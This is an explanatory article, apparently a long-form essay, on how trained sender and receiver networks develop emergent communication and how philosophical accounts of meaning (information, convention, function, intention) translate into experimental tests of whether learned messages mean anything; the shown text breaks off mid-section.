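# Emergent communication: how to test whether learned messages carry meaning for the agents that send them

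## How trained agents come to exchange messages

Emergent communication is signalling that agents learn, without being given a language, because it helps them do a task. The agents are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights. One agent, the sender, has information the other lacks, such as which picture it was shown, and produces a message. The other, the receiver, acts on the message. Training then adjusts both agents' weights according to how well the task went. At first the messages are arbitrary and the receiver guesses, but after some thousands of rounds the pair may succeed nearly every time.

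The philosopher David Lewis described a game of this kind in 1969, as part of an account of how signals can acquire meaning by convention. In the 1990s and 2000s researchers simulated such games with small, largely hand-built agents. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a 1998 simulation by Batali. The sender received a string of binary digits standing for a simple phrase such as "you smile" and encoded it as a string of characters, which the receiver had to decode. Batali wanted to know whether the characters would mirror the grammar built into the input, and they did. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, review 181 publications and place the field's rapid growth between 2016 and 2018, when researchers turned to deep networks that learn from reward. Since 2025 some researchers have moved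 to agents built on large language models, which already have a human language and can also send each other internal activations instead of text.

### Lewis's signalling game

In the smallest version, the world has two equally likely states, the sender has two signals, A and B, and the receiver has two acts. The sender sees which state holds and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal, then acts. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 2. Both players get 1 if the act is right and 0 otherwise. Neither signal suits one state better than the other.

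A strategy is a plan for every case. The sender has four: send A in state 1 and B in state 2, do the reverse, always send A, or always send B. The receiver also has four: do act 1 on A and act 2 on B, do the reverse, always do act 1, or always do act 2. Franke draws all sixteen pairs in the lecture slides *Models of Language Evolution*. The pairs' average payoffs are as follows.

| Sender's plan | A: act 1, B: act 2 | A: act 2, B: act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
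|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: A, state 2: B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| State 1: B, state 2: A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the sixteen pairs always succeed, and Lewis called these signalling systems. Swapping A and B throughout turns one into the other and leaves the payoff unchanged. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) treats the meaning of such signals as purely conventional because of this symmetry. Two other pairs always fail because the receiver matches each signal to the wrong act, even though the sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver uses a different act for each signal. The remaining twelve pairs succeed half the time, no better than guessing.

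Some of those twelve are stable even though the signals carry no information about the state. Suppose the sender always sends A and the receiver always does act 1. If only the sender changes and begins to distinguish the states, the receiver still does act 1, and if only the receiver changes and begins to respond to signals, it still receives only A. Neither gains by changing alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. Game theorists call it a pooling equilibrium because the sender sends the same signal in every state.

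Pooling is a bigger obstacle when one state is common. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of the same book, Skyrms works through a case in which state 1 comes up 90% of the time. A receiver that always does act 1 is right 90% of the time without communication. If half the senders always send A and half always send B, a receiver that starts to act on their signals is right only half the time, so it does worse than if it ignored them. Partial pooling is also possible with three states. One signal covers states 1 and 2, the other two are synonyms for state 3, and the players succeed two times in three, compared with one in three under complete pooling.

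Players can reach a signalling system without planning it. In the urn learning model, the sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls marked A or B, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls for the two acts. Each player draws a ball from the urn for the current state or signal and makes the choice marked on it. After a success, each puts the ball back along with another of the same kind, which makes the same choice more likely next time. For two equally likely states, Skyrms reports a proof that this process reaches a signalling system with probability one. With more states, *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) found that simulated players can get stuck in partial pooling. A later article by Barrett reports that 9.6% of runs failed with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight.

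### Networks in place of urns

The neural version keeps Lewis's sender and receiver but makes them neural networks. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) divides these agents into modules. The sender's perception module turns the input, such as an image, into a vector of activations, which is the sender's latent representation of that input. Its generation module turns the vector into a message, usually one symbol at a time. The receiver's understanding module turns the message back into a vector, and its action module turns that vector into a choice. The receiver may also have a perception module if it makes observations of its own.

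A channel connects the two networks. A discrete channel carries symbols from a fixed vocabulary, up to some maximum length, and a continuous channel carries vectors of real numbers. The sender is a probability distribution π(m | x) over messages m given an input x, and the receiver is a distribution over acts given m and whatever else it observes. Together they make up the protocol, the learned mapping from the sender's input to its message, and from the message to the receiver's act. The protocol exists only in the networks' weights, so finding out what it is takes experiments.

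Most experiments use one of a few kinds of game. In a referential game (also called a discrimination game), the receiver must pick the sender's target out of several candidates. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, drew two photographs from a collection covering 463 everyday concepts such as cat, apple and car. The sender saw both, knew which was the target, and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver saw the same photographs in random order and pointed at one, and both agents scored 1 if it was the target. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, used a harder version with 127 distracting images and strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. Their sender saw only the target, so its message had to be about that image, whereas a sender that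 sees both pictures can signal a comparison between them.

In a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must reproduce the sender's input from the message alone. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022), the input is an object with several attributes, each with a fixed number of possible values, and the receiver must recover the value of every attribute. The message therefore has to cover the whole object, while a message in a referential game only has to cover what separates the target from the other candidates. The paper nonetheless treats the two kinds of game as inherently similar.

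Situated games put the agents in a world where they also act, often over many steps, and use messages only as a means to some other end. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a riddle about prisoners. Each day the warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room that contains only a light switch, which serves as a one-bit channel. The prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has now been there, and they all go free if this is true but die if it is false. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, had simulated cars cross a junction. Each car saw only the cells next to it but could signal to all the others.

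### Three ways to train the pair

In all these games, researchers train the agents end to end, adjusting every part for success at the task and never teaching the meaning of a message separately. The standard method uses the gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each weight slightly to reduce the error. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the final error through each layer. A discrete channel blocks this computation because a tiny change in the sender's weights either leaves the chosen symbol unchanged or switches it to another, so no useful gradient passes from the receiver's error back to the sender.

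REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does without the slope and relies on trial and error. One round goes like this:

1. The sender takes an input x, computes a probability for each symbol and draws a message m at random from those probabilities.
2. The receiver reads m and draws an act in the same manner.
3. The game returns a reward R, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The procedure subtracts a baseline B, such as the average reward over recent rounds, and shifts the sender's weights in proportion to (R − B) ∇ log π(m | x). The last factor is the direction that makes m more probable for x.

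If the pair succeeds half the time, B is 0.5. A success raises the probability of m with strength 0.5, and a failure lowers it with the same strength. The method resembles urn learning, except that failures also make a message less likely. The receiver can learn by the same rule, but in simple games the right answer is known, so ordinary supervised learning is enough. In *Emergent Communication* (2022), the sender learns by the rule above and the receiver by supervised learning.

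Learning to communicate by trial and error is slow for two reasons. First, strings of 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow about 10^56 messages, and a batch of games samples almost none of them, so estimates of the gradient vary widely. Second, the partner's behavior changes during training. Foerster and colleagues point out that a useful message brings no reward until the receiver interprets it correctly, and the lack of reward discourages the sender from using it again.

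The Gumbel-softmax method supplies a slope by putting a differentiable stand-in in place of the symbol. Let the sender's probabilities for K symbols be p₁ to p_K. For each symbol, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute g = −log(−log u). Picking the symbol with the largest log p + g is the same as drawing from the original probabilities. The trick is to replace "pick the largest" with a graded mixture:

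w_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the mixture favors the symbol with the highest noisy score. With two symbols whose noisy scores differ by 0.8, a temperature of 1 gives a message that is 69% the higher-scoring symbol and 31% the other. At 0.1 the split is 99.97% to 0.03%, which is close to a single symbol, but the gradient is almost zero.

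Mixtures hold more information than single symbols, and agents come to depend on the extra information. When Havrylov and Titov trained agents with mixtures and then tested them with real symbols, success fell by up to 20%. They addressed this with the straight-through version, which sends only the winning symbol forwards but uses the mixture's gradient on the way back. This gradient is slightly wrong, but after 400 updates it was within 90 degrees of the true one more than 99% of the time. REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates, though it did better when messages were one symbol long. Rita and colleagues have a different reservation, which is that the receiver's exact error reaches the sender "as if they were mentally connected", and this is not possible between animals or people.

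When messages are continuous vectors, backpropagation can calculate how the receiver's error changes with each number in the message and carry that gradient back into the sender. Foerster and colleagues' DIAL system used continuous messages only during training. It added random noise to the sender's real-valued output, then passed the result through a function that squeezed it between 0 and 1. The noise distorted values in the middle of the range most, so the sender learned to produce values near 0 or 1. After training, the researchers could round each message to a single bit with little loss. Agents that exchange discrete symbols at run time may therefore have learned using continuous messages.

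The comparison system, RIAL, learned its messages by trial and error, estimating each one's value from the rewards that followed. With three prisoners, both systems solved the riddle within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that did not share weights did no better than agents without a channel. In another task, each agent saw a handwritten digit and could send four one-bit messages to convey it. RIAL failed to learn, while DIAL developed a binary code for the digits. Foerster and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified game in which the reward is +1 or −1, depending on a bit that each player sees and on the receiver's action. Before any code exists, every message earns +1 as often as −1, so all messages have an average reward of zero and trial and error gives no basis for favouring one. The gradient that DIAL sends through the channel also depends on what the receiver saw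 and did, so its contributions do not cancel.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept the channel continuous throughout. In their system, CommNet, each agent receives the average of the other agents' activation vectors, updates its own, and repeats this before acting. They tested it on a game in which five agents, drawn from a pool of 500, must each pull a different lever while knowing only their own identity. CommNet agents pulled 94% of the levers when trained by reward and 99% when trained on worked solutions. Agents without a channel pulled 59%, which is a weak baseline because pulling levers at random would give about 67%. The traffic junction task is a fairer comparison. With the best type of network, 1.6% of runs ended in a collision with CommNet, compared with 8.4% with discrete symbols and 9.4% with no communication.

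Results like these made continuous channels attractive to engineers, but Lazaridou and Baroni note that a vector passed between two networks is effectively one more layer in a single larger network. In their view, the discrete bottleneck is what makes a simulation truly multi-agent.

### What success at the task leaves open

Agents can score highly without communicating. The silent cars at the junction avoided collisions in about nine runs out of ten, and the receiver in Skyrms's unequal game is right 90% of the time while ignoring every signal. A high score in a well-balanced referential game does require communication, because a receiver that ignores the message can only guess. Even then, the score shows little about what the message conveys.

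Lazaridou and colleagues tried two designs of sender. One, built to compare the two images feature by feature, used up to 58 of its 100 symbols and had a success rate of 100%. The other, a generic network, used only 2 symbols and had a success rate of 99%. Two symbols are enough for any pair of pictures if the agents share a way of ranking them, for instance "A if the target is the brighter one, B if it is the darker". The researchers thought the two symbols roughly stood for living and non-living things. The success rate is equally consistent with both readings and with many others.

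### Mutual information, probes and interventions

To choose between such readings researchers need to measure the protocol itself. A common first step is to ask how strongly messages depend on inputs. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; M) = Σ p(x, m) log₂ [ p(x, m) / (p(x) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations of input x and message m, and the result is in bits. Suppose the sender in Lewis's game sends A in state 1 and B in state 2 three times out of four, and the other signal otherwise. The two matching combinations then have probability 3/8 each and the two mismatched ones 1/8 each, whereas all four would have probability 1/4 if the signal were independent of the state. The sum is 2 × 3/8 × log₂(1.5) + 2 × 1/8 × log₂(0.5), or 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits. A pooling sender scores 0 bits and a faultless sender scores 1,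 so a sender that is right three times out of four conveys less than a fifth of the information available.

Skyrms distinguishes the information a signal carries about the state from the information it carries about the act that follows. Both reach their maximum in a signalling system, but also in the two sender-receiver pairs that always fail. Mutual information measures how strongly the variables depend on each other and doesn't show whether the code works.

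A probe is a small separate model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input, such as an object's colour, from the messages or an agent's activations. If it predicts well on new examples, the property can be recovered from those messages or activations. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from its own learning, so a careful study also trains a probe on scrambled labels and compares the two. Even if the first probe clearly does better, this does not show whether the receiver uses the property.

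Correlation has a similar weakness. Two cars that both see a third may signal and brake at the same moments even if neither responds to the other's signals. A researcher can test for a response with an intervention, changing the message one car receives while holding everything else fixed, including what that car sees. If the car was braking and now drives on, the original message was affecting it.

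Researchers can also change the sender's input. Lazaridou and Baroni report that Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated the two-photograph game in 2018, training the agents on the usual pictures and then testing them on blobs of random noise. The agents did nearly as well as before. A blob of noise shows nothing living or non-living, so the symbols in those rounds could not have conveyed what kind of thing was in the picture. Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that the agents were probably comparing shallow visual properties of the two images.

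## What it would take for a message to have meaning

The agents' messages about noise could count as meaningless, because noise contains no cats or cars, or as accurate reports of brightness or texture. The tester has to settle what counts as meaning before more data from the same agents could help choose between these descriptions. Philosophers have located meaning in the information a signal carries, in a convention among its users, in the function it serves, and in what its sender intends. These accounts mostly agree about a perfect code between cooperative partners, but they disagree about mistakes, lies, and whether a trained network can mean anything at all.

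### Information

Skyrms, in the book *Signals*, defines a signal's content by how it shifts the probabilities of states. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, sets out the calculation. Take the probability of a state given the signal, divide it by the state's probability without the signal, and take the logarithm to base 2. Doing this for every state gives a list of numbers, the content vector:

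content of m = ⟨ log₂ [P(s₁ | m) / P(s₁)], log₂ [P(s₂ | m) / P(s₂)], … ⟩

A positive entry in the vector means that the signal makes the state more likely, a negative entry that it makes the state less likely, and zero that it makes no difference. If two states are equally likely and signal A raises the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, the entry for state 1 is log₂(0.9/0.5), or +0.85 bits. The probability of state 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so its entry is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. The amount of information in the signal is the average of the entries, weighted by each state's probability after the signal: 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. Franke's *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning* identifies this average as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Averaging again over all the sender's signals gives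 the mutual information between states and signals. Unlike either average, the vector shows which states a signal favours.

Skyrms also derives a proposition from the vector. If a signal rules out a state, that state's entry is minus infinity, and the signal's proposition is that one of the remaining states holds. Birch's example is a call with the vector ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩. If the four states were equally likely beforehand, the first two now have probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4, and the call means "state 1 or state 2". Signal A in the two-state example has a content vector but rules nothing out, so its proposition is only that one of the two states holds.

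On this account, even the messages of an untrained sender with random weights have meaning, as long as its symbols happen to vary with its inputs. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) note in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that a signal's informational content depends only on how common each state is and on what the sender does, not on how well the receiver responds.

Skyrms's meanings are also meanings for an observer. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) describes them as an outsider's estimates of what the sender probably perceived or what the receiver will probably do. Neither agent has to make such an estimate. The outsider also has to list the possible states, and Birch warns that it is hard to pick out the relevant ones outside simple models. In the photograph game, one symbol could have large entries both in a vector over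 "living" and "non-living" and in a vector over "brighter" and "darker".

Philosophers disagree about how much of meaning the vector captures. Isaac (2018) treats it as a complete representation of a signal's information content, and regards natural and conventional meaning as two kinds of the same thing. Artiga, in *Models, Information and Meaning*, agrees that signalling models have taught philosophers a good deal about content, but denies that they support the idea that meaning is a kind of information. Much of the doubt comes from the problem of error.

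### Why a correlation cannot be false

Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards, and now and then one gives it on seeing a cheetah. It is natural to describe that call as false, but Birch shows that it can't be false on Skyrms's account. To be false, the call must have content that excludes cheetahs, so the probability of a cheetah given the call must be zero. But Skyrms treats probabilities as frequencies, so a single call at a cheetah raises that probability above zero and changes the content to "leopard or cheetah", which is true.

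The 90% sender has the same problem, because its mistakes broaden the content of A but never make A false. Franke adds that if senders sometimes make mistakes in every state, every signal has the same empty proposition as its content.

An obvious repair is to set a threshold, so that a signal means state 1 if it leaves less than a 1% chance of any other state. Fred Dretske, whose 1981 theory of information Skyrms generalised, considered this and rejected it. If a signal carries the information that B and the information that C, it should carry the information that B and C. Under a threshold, B and C could each pass with a probability of 99.5%, while their conjunction failed with a probability of only 99%. Information should also survive being passed along a chain of signals, but under a threshold it may not, because small chances of error add up. Birch considers both principles worth keeping.

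For Skyrms, a signal misinforms if it raises the probability of a state that does not hold or lowers the probability of the one that does, and it is deceptive if the sender systematically profits from this at the receiver's expense. One of his examples is the firefly *Photuris*, whose females imitate the mating flashes of another firefly, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond.

Franke reduces the case to a game with three states, whose probabilities are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. Both players want act 1 in state 1 and act 2 in state 2. In state 3 the sender wants act 1, but the receiver would be better off with act 2. At equilibrium, the sender sends A in states 1 and 3, and the receiver responds to A with act 1. After A, state 1 has a probability of 2/3 and state 3 a probability of 1/3. Each probability is 5/3 of its prior value, so the vector's entry for each state is 0.74 bits.

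The vector is therefore the same for the honest use and the trick. Misinformation doesn't distinguish them either, because an honest A in state 1 also raises the probability of state 3, which is not the actual state. They differ in their payoffs, which Skyrms has to bring in separately to define deception.

### Convention

Lewis starts with what the players do and why they keep doing it. Planer and Godfrey-Smith retell one of his examples, the lantern code of the American Revolution, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*. The sexton of a Boston church hangs one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere prepares the defence to match. The opposite code would have worked just as well, and each man keeps to this one because the other does. The foreword to Lewis's *Convention* calls this indifference between codes the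 keynote of conventionality, and gives the example of a red light, which could have meant "go".

Lewis thought a description of this kind leaves out nothing important, even though it never mentions meaning. In a passage that Franke quotes, Lewis concludes that "what has been said must somehow imply that the signals have their meanings". Franke defines a signal's indicative meaning as the set of states in which the sender sends it, and its imperative meaning as the set of acts it triggers.

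A convention makes it possible for a message to be false. If the sexton miscounts and hangs two lanterns when the army is coming by land, the message is false because two lanterns mean "sea" in the code. This works only while mistakes remain exceptions. If the sexton regularly hung two lanterns for land attacks, the states behind the signal would come to include land attacks, and its content would again be "land or sea", which is true in both cases. Lewis largely avoided the problem by considering only players whose common interest predominates, so his account does not cover the fireflies.

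Taken strictly, the account also leaves out most trained networks. Lewis's players are rational, know each other's interests and expect each other to conform, so their signals have meaning for them and not just for an onlooker. A network that turns pixels into symbols has no such expectations. Skyrms later dropped these requirements. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008), signals acquire meaning when the players reach an equilibrium at which information passes between them. Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four processes that can lead to such an equilibrium: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of successful neighbours and rational choice.

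On the weaker version, a trained pair has a convention if its code is stable. Shea and colleagues report that the philosopher Simon Huttegger requires a strict equilibrium, in which any player who changes alone does worse. This excludes pooling, because a sender whom the receiver ignores can switch signals without doing worse. Checking stability in networks takes some care, because gradient training can stop where no small change in the weights helps but a larger one would. A tester could freeze one agent, retrain the other from several starting points and see whether it finds a better reply.

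### Function

Ruth Millikan's theory, published in 1984, explains a signal's content by what the signal is for. The general approach is called teleosemantics. It borrows the biologist's notion of function, the effect of a trait that explains why selection favoured it, as making insulin explains why animals have a pancreas. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, gives three conditions for a state to be a representation:

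1. It passes between a sender and a receiver.
2. The sender has the function of producing it when a particular state of the world holds.
3. The receiver has the function of acting in a particular way when the sender produces it.

A message's content is whatever state of the world explains why the receiver's response succeeded in the past. *Teleosemantics* applies this idea to vervet monkeys, which run up trees at the leopard call, look up at the eagle call and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when the response it prompts would help the monkey survive.

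A signal is false when its functional content does not match the situation. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a sensory system that cannot tell nutritious flies from harmless specks and sends one signal for both. The signal carries the information "fly or speck". The creature gains only when it catches a fly, so the functional content is "fly", and the signal is false when a speck triggers it. False signals can outnumber true ones, provided the true ones are what keep the signal in use. It is harder to say whether a leopard call given at a cheetah is false. It is false only if leopards in particular, and not large predators in general, account for the monkeys' response, and Birch notes that the history of selection may not settle this.

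Shea and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. A signal has functional content only if some selection process maintains the equilibrium and the receiver responds differently to at least one other signal. The content is then a list of weights, one for each state:

1. Find each player's baseline, the average payoff when the receiver ignores signals and always does the best single act.
2. For each state in which the sender sends the signal, work out how far each player's payoff exceeds the baseline. Keep the state only if both players gain, and use the smaller gain.
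3. Multiply that gain by the probability of the state given the signal.
4. Scale the results so that they add up to 1.

In one of their examples, the sender and receiver share the same payoffs and have only two signals for three equally likely states. The sender sends A in states 1 and 2 and B in state 3. The receiver responds to A with act 1, which pays 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. It responds to B with act 3, which pays 10 in state 3. If the receiver ignored the signals, its best choice would be act 3, which pays 2, 0 and 10 in the three states, an average of 4. Compared with that average, the response to A gains 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, so A's functional content is only "state 1", although its informational content is "state 1 or state 2".

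This result is awkward because the definition seems to make A false whenever the sender sends it in state 2, even though the sender has only two signals and uses them as well as possible. Shea and colleagues do not count this as false content. The apparent falsehood would also vanish with a small change in payoffs. If act 1 had a payoff of 4.1 in state 2 instead of 4, state 2 would enter the content with a weight of about 3%.

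The definition does better on a mating game. Males are of high or low quality and can make a display, which lowers a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. If a female accepts a male, he gets 2, and she gets 2 if he is of high quality and 0 if not. If she refuses, both get 1. At one equilibrium, high-quality males always display, low-quality males sometimes do, and females accept half of the males that display. A low-quality male that displays gets an average of 1.5, minus 0.5 for the display. This leaves him with 1, the same as he gets without displaying, so he has no reason to display more or less often.

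After a display, the male is equally likely to be of high or low quality. The display rules out neither possibility, so it has no propositional content on Skyrms's account. But mating leaves both parties above their baselines only if the male is of high quality, so the display's functional content is "high quality". A low-quality male's display is therefore false. Shea and colleagues call it deception if the female accepts and attempted deception if she refuses.

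They distinguish both from withholding information. In another game, which Skyrms describes as deceptive, the sender uses one signal for two states so that the receiver will choose a compromise. The compromise gives the receiver 8 instead of a possible 10, and the sender 10 instead of 2. Shea and colleagues disagree that this is deceptive, because the receiver still does better than its baseline and the signal means "state 1 or state 2", which is true.

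Birch argues that theories treating falsehood as a malfunction cannot explain a liar whose signalling works just as evolution shaped it. Shea and colleagues avoid this objection because, on their account, the low-quality male's signal can be false even though nothing in him is broken. Birch prefers to define content by the information a signal *would* carry at the nearest equilibrium in which every state has its own signal. For the 90% sender, that is presumably the equilibrium in which A always goes with state 1, so A means state 1 and one A in ten is false. The proposal depends on the definition of "nearest", which could mean the smallest change in behaviour or the shortest time to get there, and some games have no such equilibrium.

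Functional content follows from what the receiver does with the message and what both agents gain, even if neither agent understands this, so it does not depend on an observer in the way that Skyrms's does. Whether training can confer functions is less certain. Skyrms notes that the standard equation for evolution by natural selection also describes a limiting case of reinforcement learning, and Planer and Godfrey-Smith include any process that keeps successful behaviour and drops the rest. Agents that learn by REINFORCE fit this description well, but when a gradient passes through the channel, training computes a direction of improvement without trying out rival messages. Shea and colleagues speak more broadly of processes in which the consequences of behaviour feed back into the rules that produce it, and gradient training would seem to be one. A further difficulty arises once training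 stops and the weights no longer change, because the calculation above requires a process that *maintains* the equilibrium, although past selection is enough for Millikan.

Researchers can rerun a network's history, which they can't do with an animal's. Franke proposes that a signal means a state only if the sender came to use it in that state because of the receiver's response, and the response evolved because of that use. Franke admits that "because" is vague here. A tester could remove one state from training and see whether the receiver still learns the response. In the firefly game, the receiver should still learn to answer A with act 1 if state 3 never occurs. If state 1 never occurs, act 2 is always best for the receiver, so it should not learn that response. Together, these results would be evidence that A means state 1, even though the sender also uses it in state 3.

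### Intention

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning. If a patient's spots mean measles, the patient must have measles. Three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rang them by mistake. Grice calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. Skyrms's information fits Grice's description of natural meaning, though Skyrms rejects the division and holds that all meaning is natural. The division matters for testing because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to genuine representation.

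Grice argues that nonnatural meaning requires more than reliable causes and effects. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are going to a dance, and anyone who sees them do so tends to conclude that they are going to one. But someone who puts on the coat is not thereby *telling* anyone anything. The example has regular links from state to signal and from signal to response, and many experiments on trained agents establish only these two links.

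The missing condition is a particular kind of intention, which Grice identifies by ruling out cases. The sender must intend to produce an effect in an audience, intend the audience to recognise this intention, and intend that recognition to help bring the effect about. Someone who leaves B's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to suspect B, but the plan works only if the intention stays hidden. Herod makes his intention plain when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, but the head would convince her that John was dead anyway. Similarly, a photograph of a man's wife with another man would arouse his suspicion even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he took it as an attempt to inform him.

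Grice adds that recognizing the speaker's intention must give the audience a reason to respond, not just cause the response. If someone automatically blushed whenever they understood a certain grunt as a request to blush, Grice would not say that the grunt meant anything. A receiver whose weights map a symbol to an action looks uncomfortably like this person.

On this account, a message has its meaning for the sender first, and it can be false. Whether a network can mean something in this sense depends on how strictly one defines "intention". Grice does not require a conscious plan before every utterance, and he allows that a red traffic light means "stop" through some sort of reference to somebody's intentions. Emergent codes cannot get their meaning that way, because no designer chose what the symbols would stand for. As Franke explains, Lewis argued that conventional signals satisfy Grice's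 definition because one can justify each player's choice by a chain of beliefs and intentions about the other, even if the players never go through that chain themselves. Franke objects that this makes sense only for agents that could reason this way, which excludes flowers and neurons. It would also exclude small sender networks.

Planer and Godfrey-Smith think the boundary is gradual. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, steals food by imitating other species' alarm calls, and is more likely to switch calls after an attempt fails. This takes some sensitivity to the audience, though perhaps no idea of what the audience believes. Some artificial agents also show some sensitivity to their audience. Zubek and colleagues describe a 2019 system by Jaques and others in which agents earned extra reward for influencing each other. Each agent measured its influence by estimating how the other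 messages it could have sent would have affected its partner's actions. These agents learned faster and earned more reward. But they were predicting their partner's behaviour, while Grice's definition concerns the partner's recognition of an intention.

### Is a mapping too thin?

Zubek and colleagues object more generally that most models of emergent communication treat meaning as a mapping from symbols to things. They trace the habit to Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which concerns reproducing a message at the far end of a channel, and to Skyrms's use of that theory to interpret Lewis. Lewis's book uses the word "coordination" 138 times and "information" 11 times, while Skyrms's uses "coordination" 7 times and "information" 358 times.

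They argue that human languages are nothing like a simple two-way mapping. Many words correspond to no object or event, speakers tolerate and even exploit ambiguity, and much depends on how an exchange unfolds over time. They would rather study how signals influence what agents do in a shared environment.

A search for mappings could miss categories that agents develop themselves. In a 2005 simulation by Steels and Belpaeme, which Zubek and colleagues describe, two agents saw the same four colour samples, and one named a sample for the other to find. The agents' colour categories developed along with their words for them as they played, and no division of the colours was marked as correct. A tester who looked for a word for each colour on a ready-made list would have assumed categories that the agents might not have. This objection applies most directly to Skyrms's vector, which has one entry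 for each state on a fixed list. It applies somewhat less to functional content, because that depends on action and payoff, but Shea and colleagues also express functional content as weights over a list that the modeller supplies.

A deflationary reply is that a message's meaning is just its use in coordination. *Information and Meaning* (Grim, St. Denis and Kokalis, 2004) supported this view with a 64 by 64 grid of small neural networks. Food and predators drifted across the grid at random. A network could open its mouth to feed, hide, or make either of two sounds that its eight neighbours would hear, and each action used energy. After every 100 rounds, any network with a more successful neighbour was partly trained to behave like its most successful neighbour.

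Nothing in Grim and colleagues' simulation rewarded communication, but communities that used two sounds as signals still emerged from networks with random starting weights. The networks made one sound when fed and opened their mouths when they heard it, and they made the other when hurt and hid when they heard it. Grim and colleagues take "functional coordination alone" as the measure of meaningful communication. They compare looking for some further thing that is *the* meaning to the old search for a spark of life inside each organism. They also concede that their simulation may contain nothing that literally means anything.

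Planer and Godfrey-Smith take a milder position. Following Lewis, they hold that once we have fully described what sender and receiver do, what they achieve by it and why they keep doing it, there is nothing more to explain. A signal can be related to the world in several ways at once, and it is a mistake to ask which is the real meaning.

The milder view suits an experimenter better, because coordination alone is too coarse a measure. A pair gets the same score for failing whether the sender sent a false message or the receiver misread a true one. The two senders that Lazaridou and colleagues trained on photographs both scored almost perfectly, but they used such different numbers of symbols that their messages are very unlikely to have had the same content. To describe such differences, an experimenter needs separate findings about information, stability, function and intention. For each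 account, the table lists a finding that would support the claim that a message has meaning in that sense and one that would count against it.

| Account | Finding in favour | Finding against |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The message shifts the probabilities of states, and the shift also appears on new inputs | The probabilities stay the same whichever message the sender sends |
| Convention | Neither agent gains by changing alone, and other training runs settle on different codes that work equally well | One agent can abandon the code at no cost, or only one code could have worked |
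| Function | The receiver's response to the message pays off in a particular state, and does not form if that state is missing from training | The receiver acts the same way on every message, or the response forms without that state |
| Intention | The sender adapts its message to what the receiver knows, and the receiver responds because it takes the message as meant to inform | The sender sends the same message whatever the receiver knows, or the response is the same when the receiver has evidence that the message was an accident |

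## Testing whether the receiver uses the message

A message that the receiver ignores may still carry plenty of information, but it cannot be a convention or have a function. Testers therefore need separate evidence about the sender and the receiver. The usual terms come from Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if some message from another agent would change its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues call both definitions very loose. Most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree, so in practice testers need to measure how strongly an agent signals or listens.

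Positive signalling does not imply positive listening because it concerns the sender alone. A car's brake lights come on when the driver brakes, whether or not anyone is behind. Lowe and colleagues found a case of positive signalling without positive listening in trained agents, even though training rewards success and an unread message can't contribute to it. They also surveyed the measures then in use and found only one explicitly designed to detect listening.

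### Messages with no readers

The agents played matrix games. In each round, two agents saw two payoff tables, one for each agent, showing the reward for every combination of actions. One agent, chosen at random, sent a symbol, the other sent one back, and then both acted at the same time. The games had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent and 4, 6 or 10 symbols. The agents' interests overlapped only partly. Each agent was a small network trained with REINFORCE, with shared layers leading to one output for actions and another for messages.

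When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. They settled on a single act or, in games where one player's gain was the other's loss, cycled through their acts. Lowe and colleagues then drew every payoff afresh in each round, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, which made the partner's act harder to predict. Now the agents' messages began to reveal what they were about to do. The measure of this was speaker consistency:

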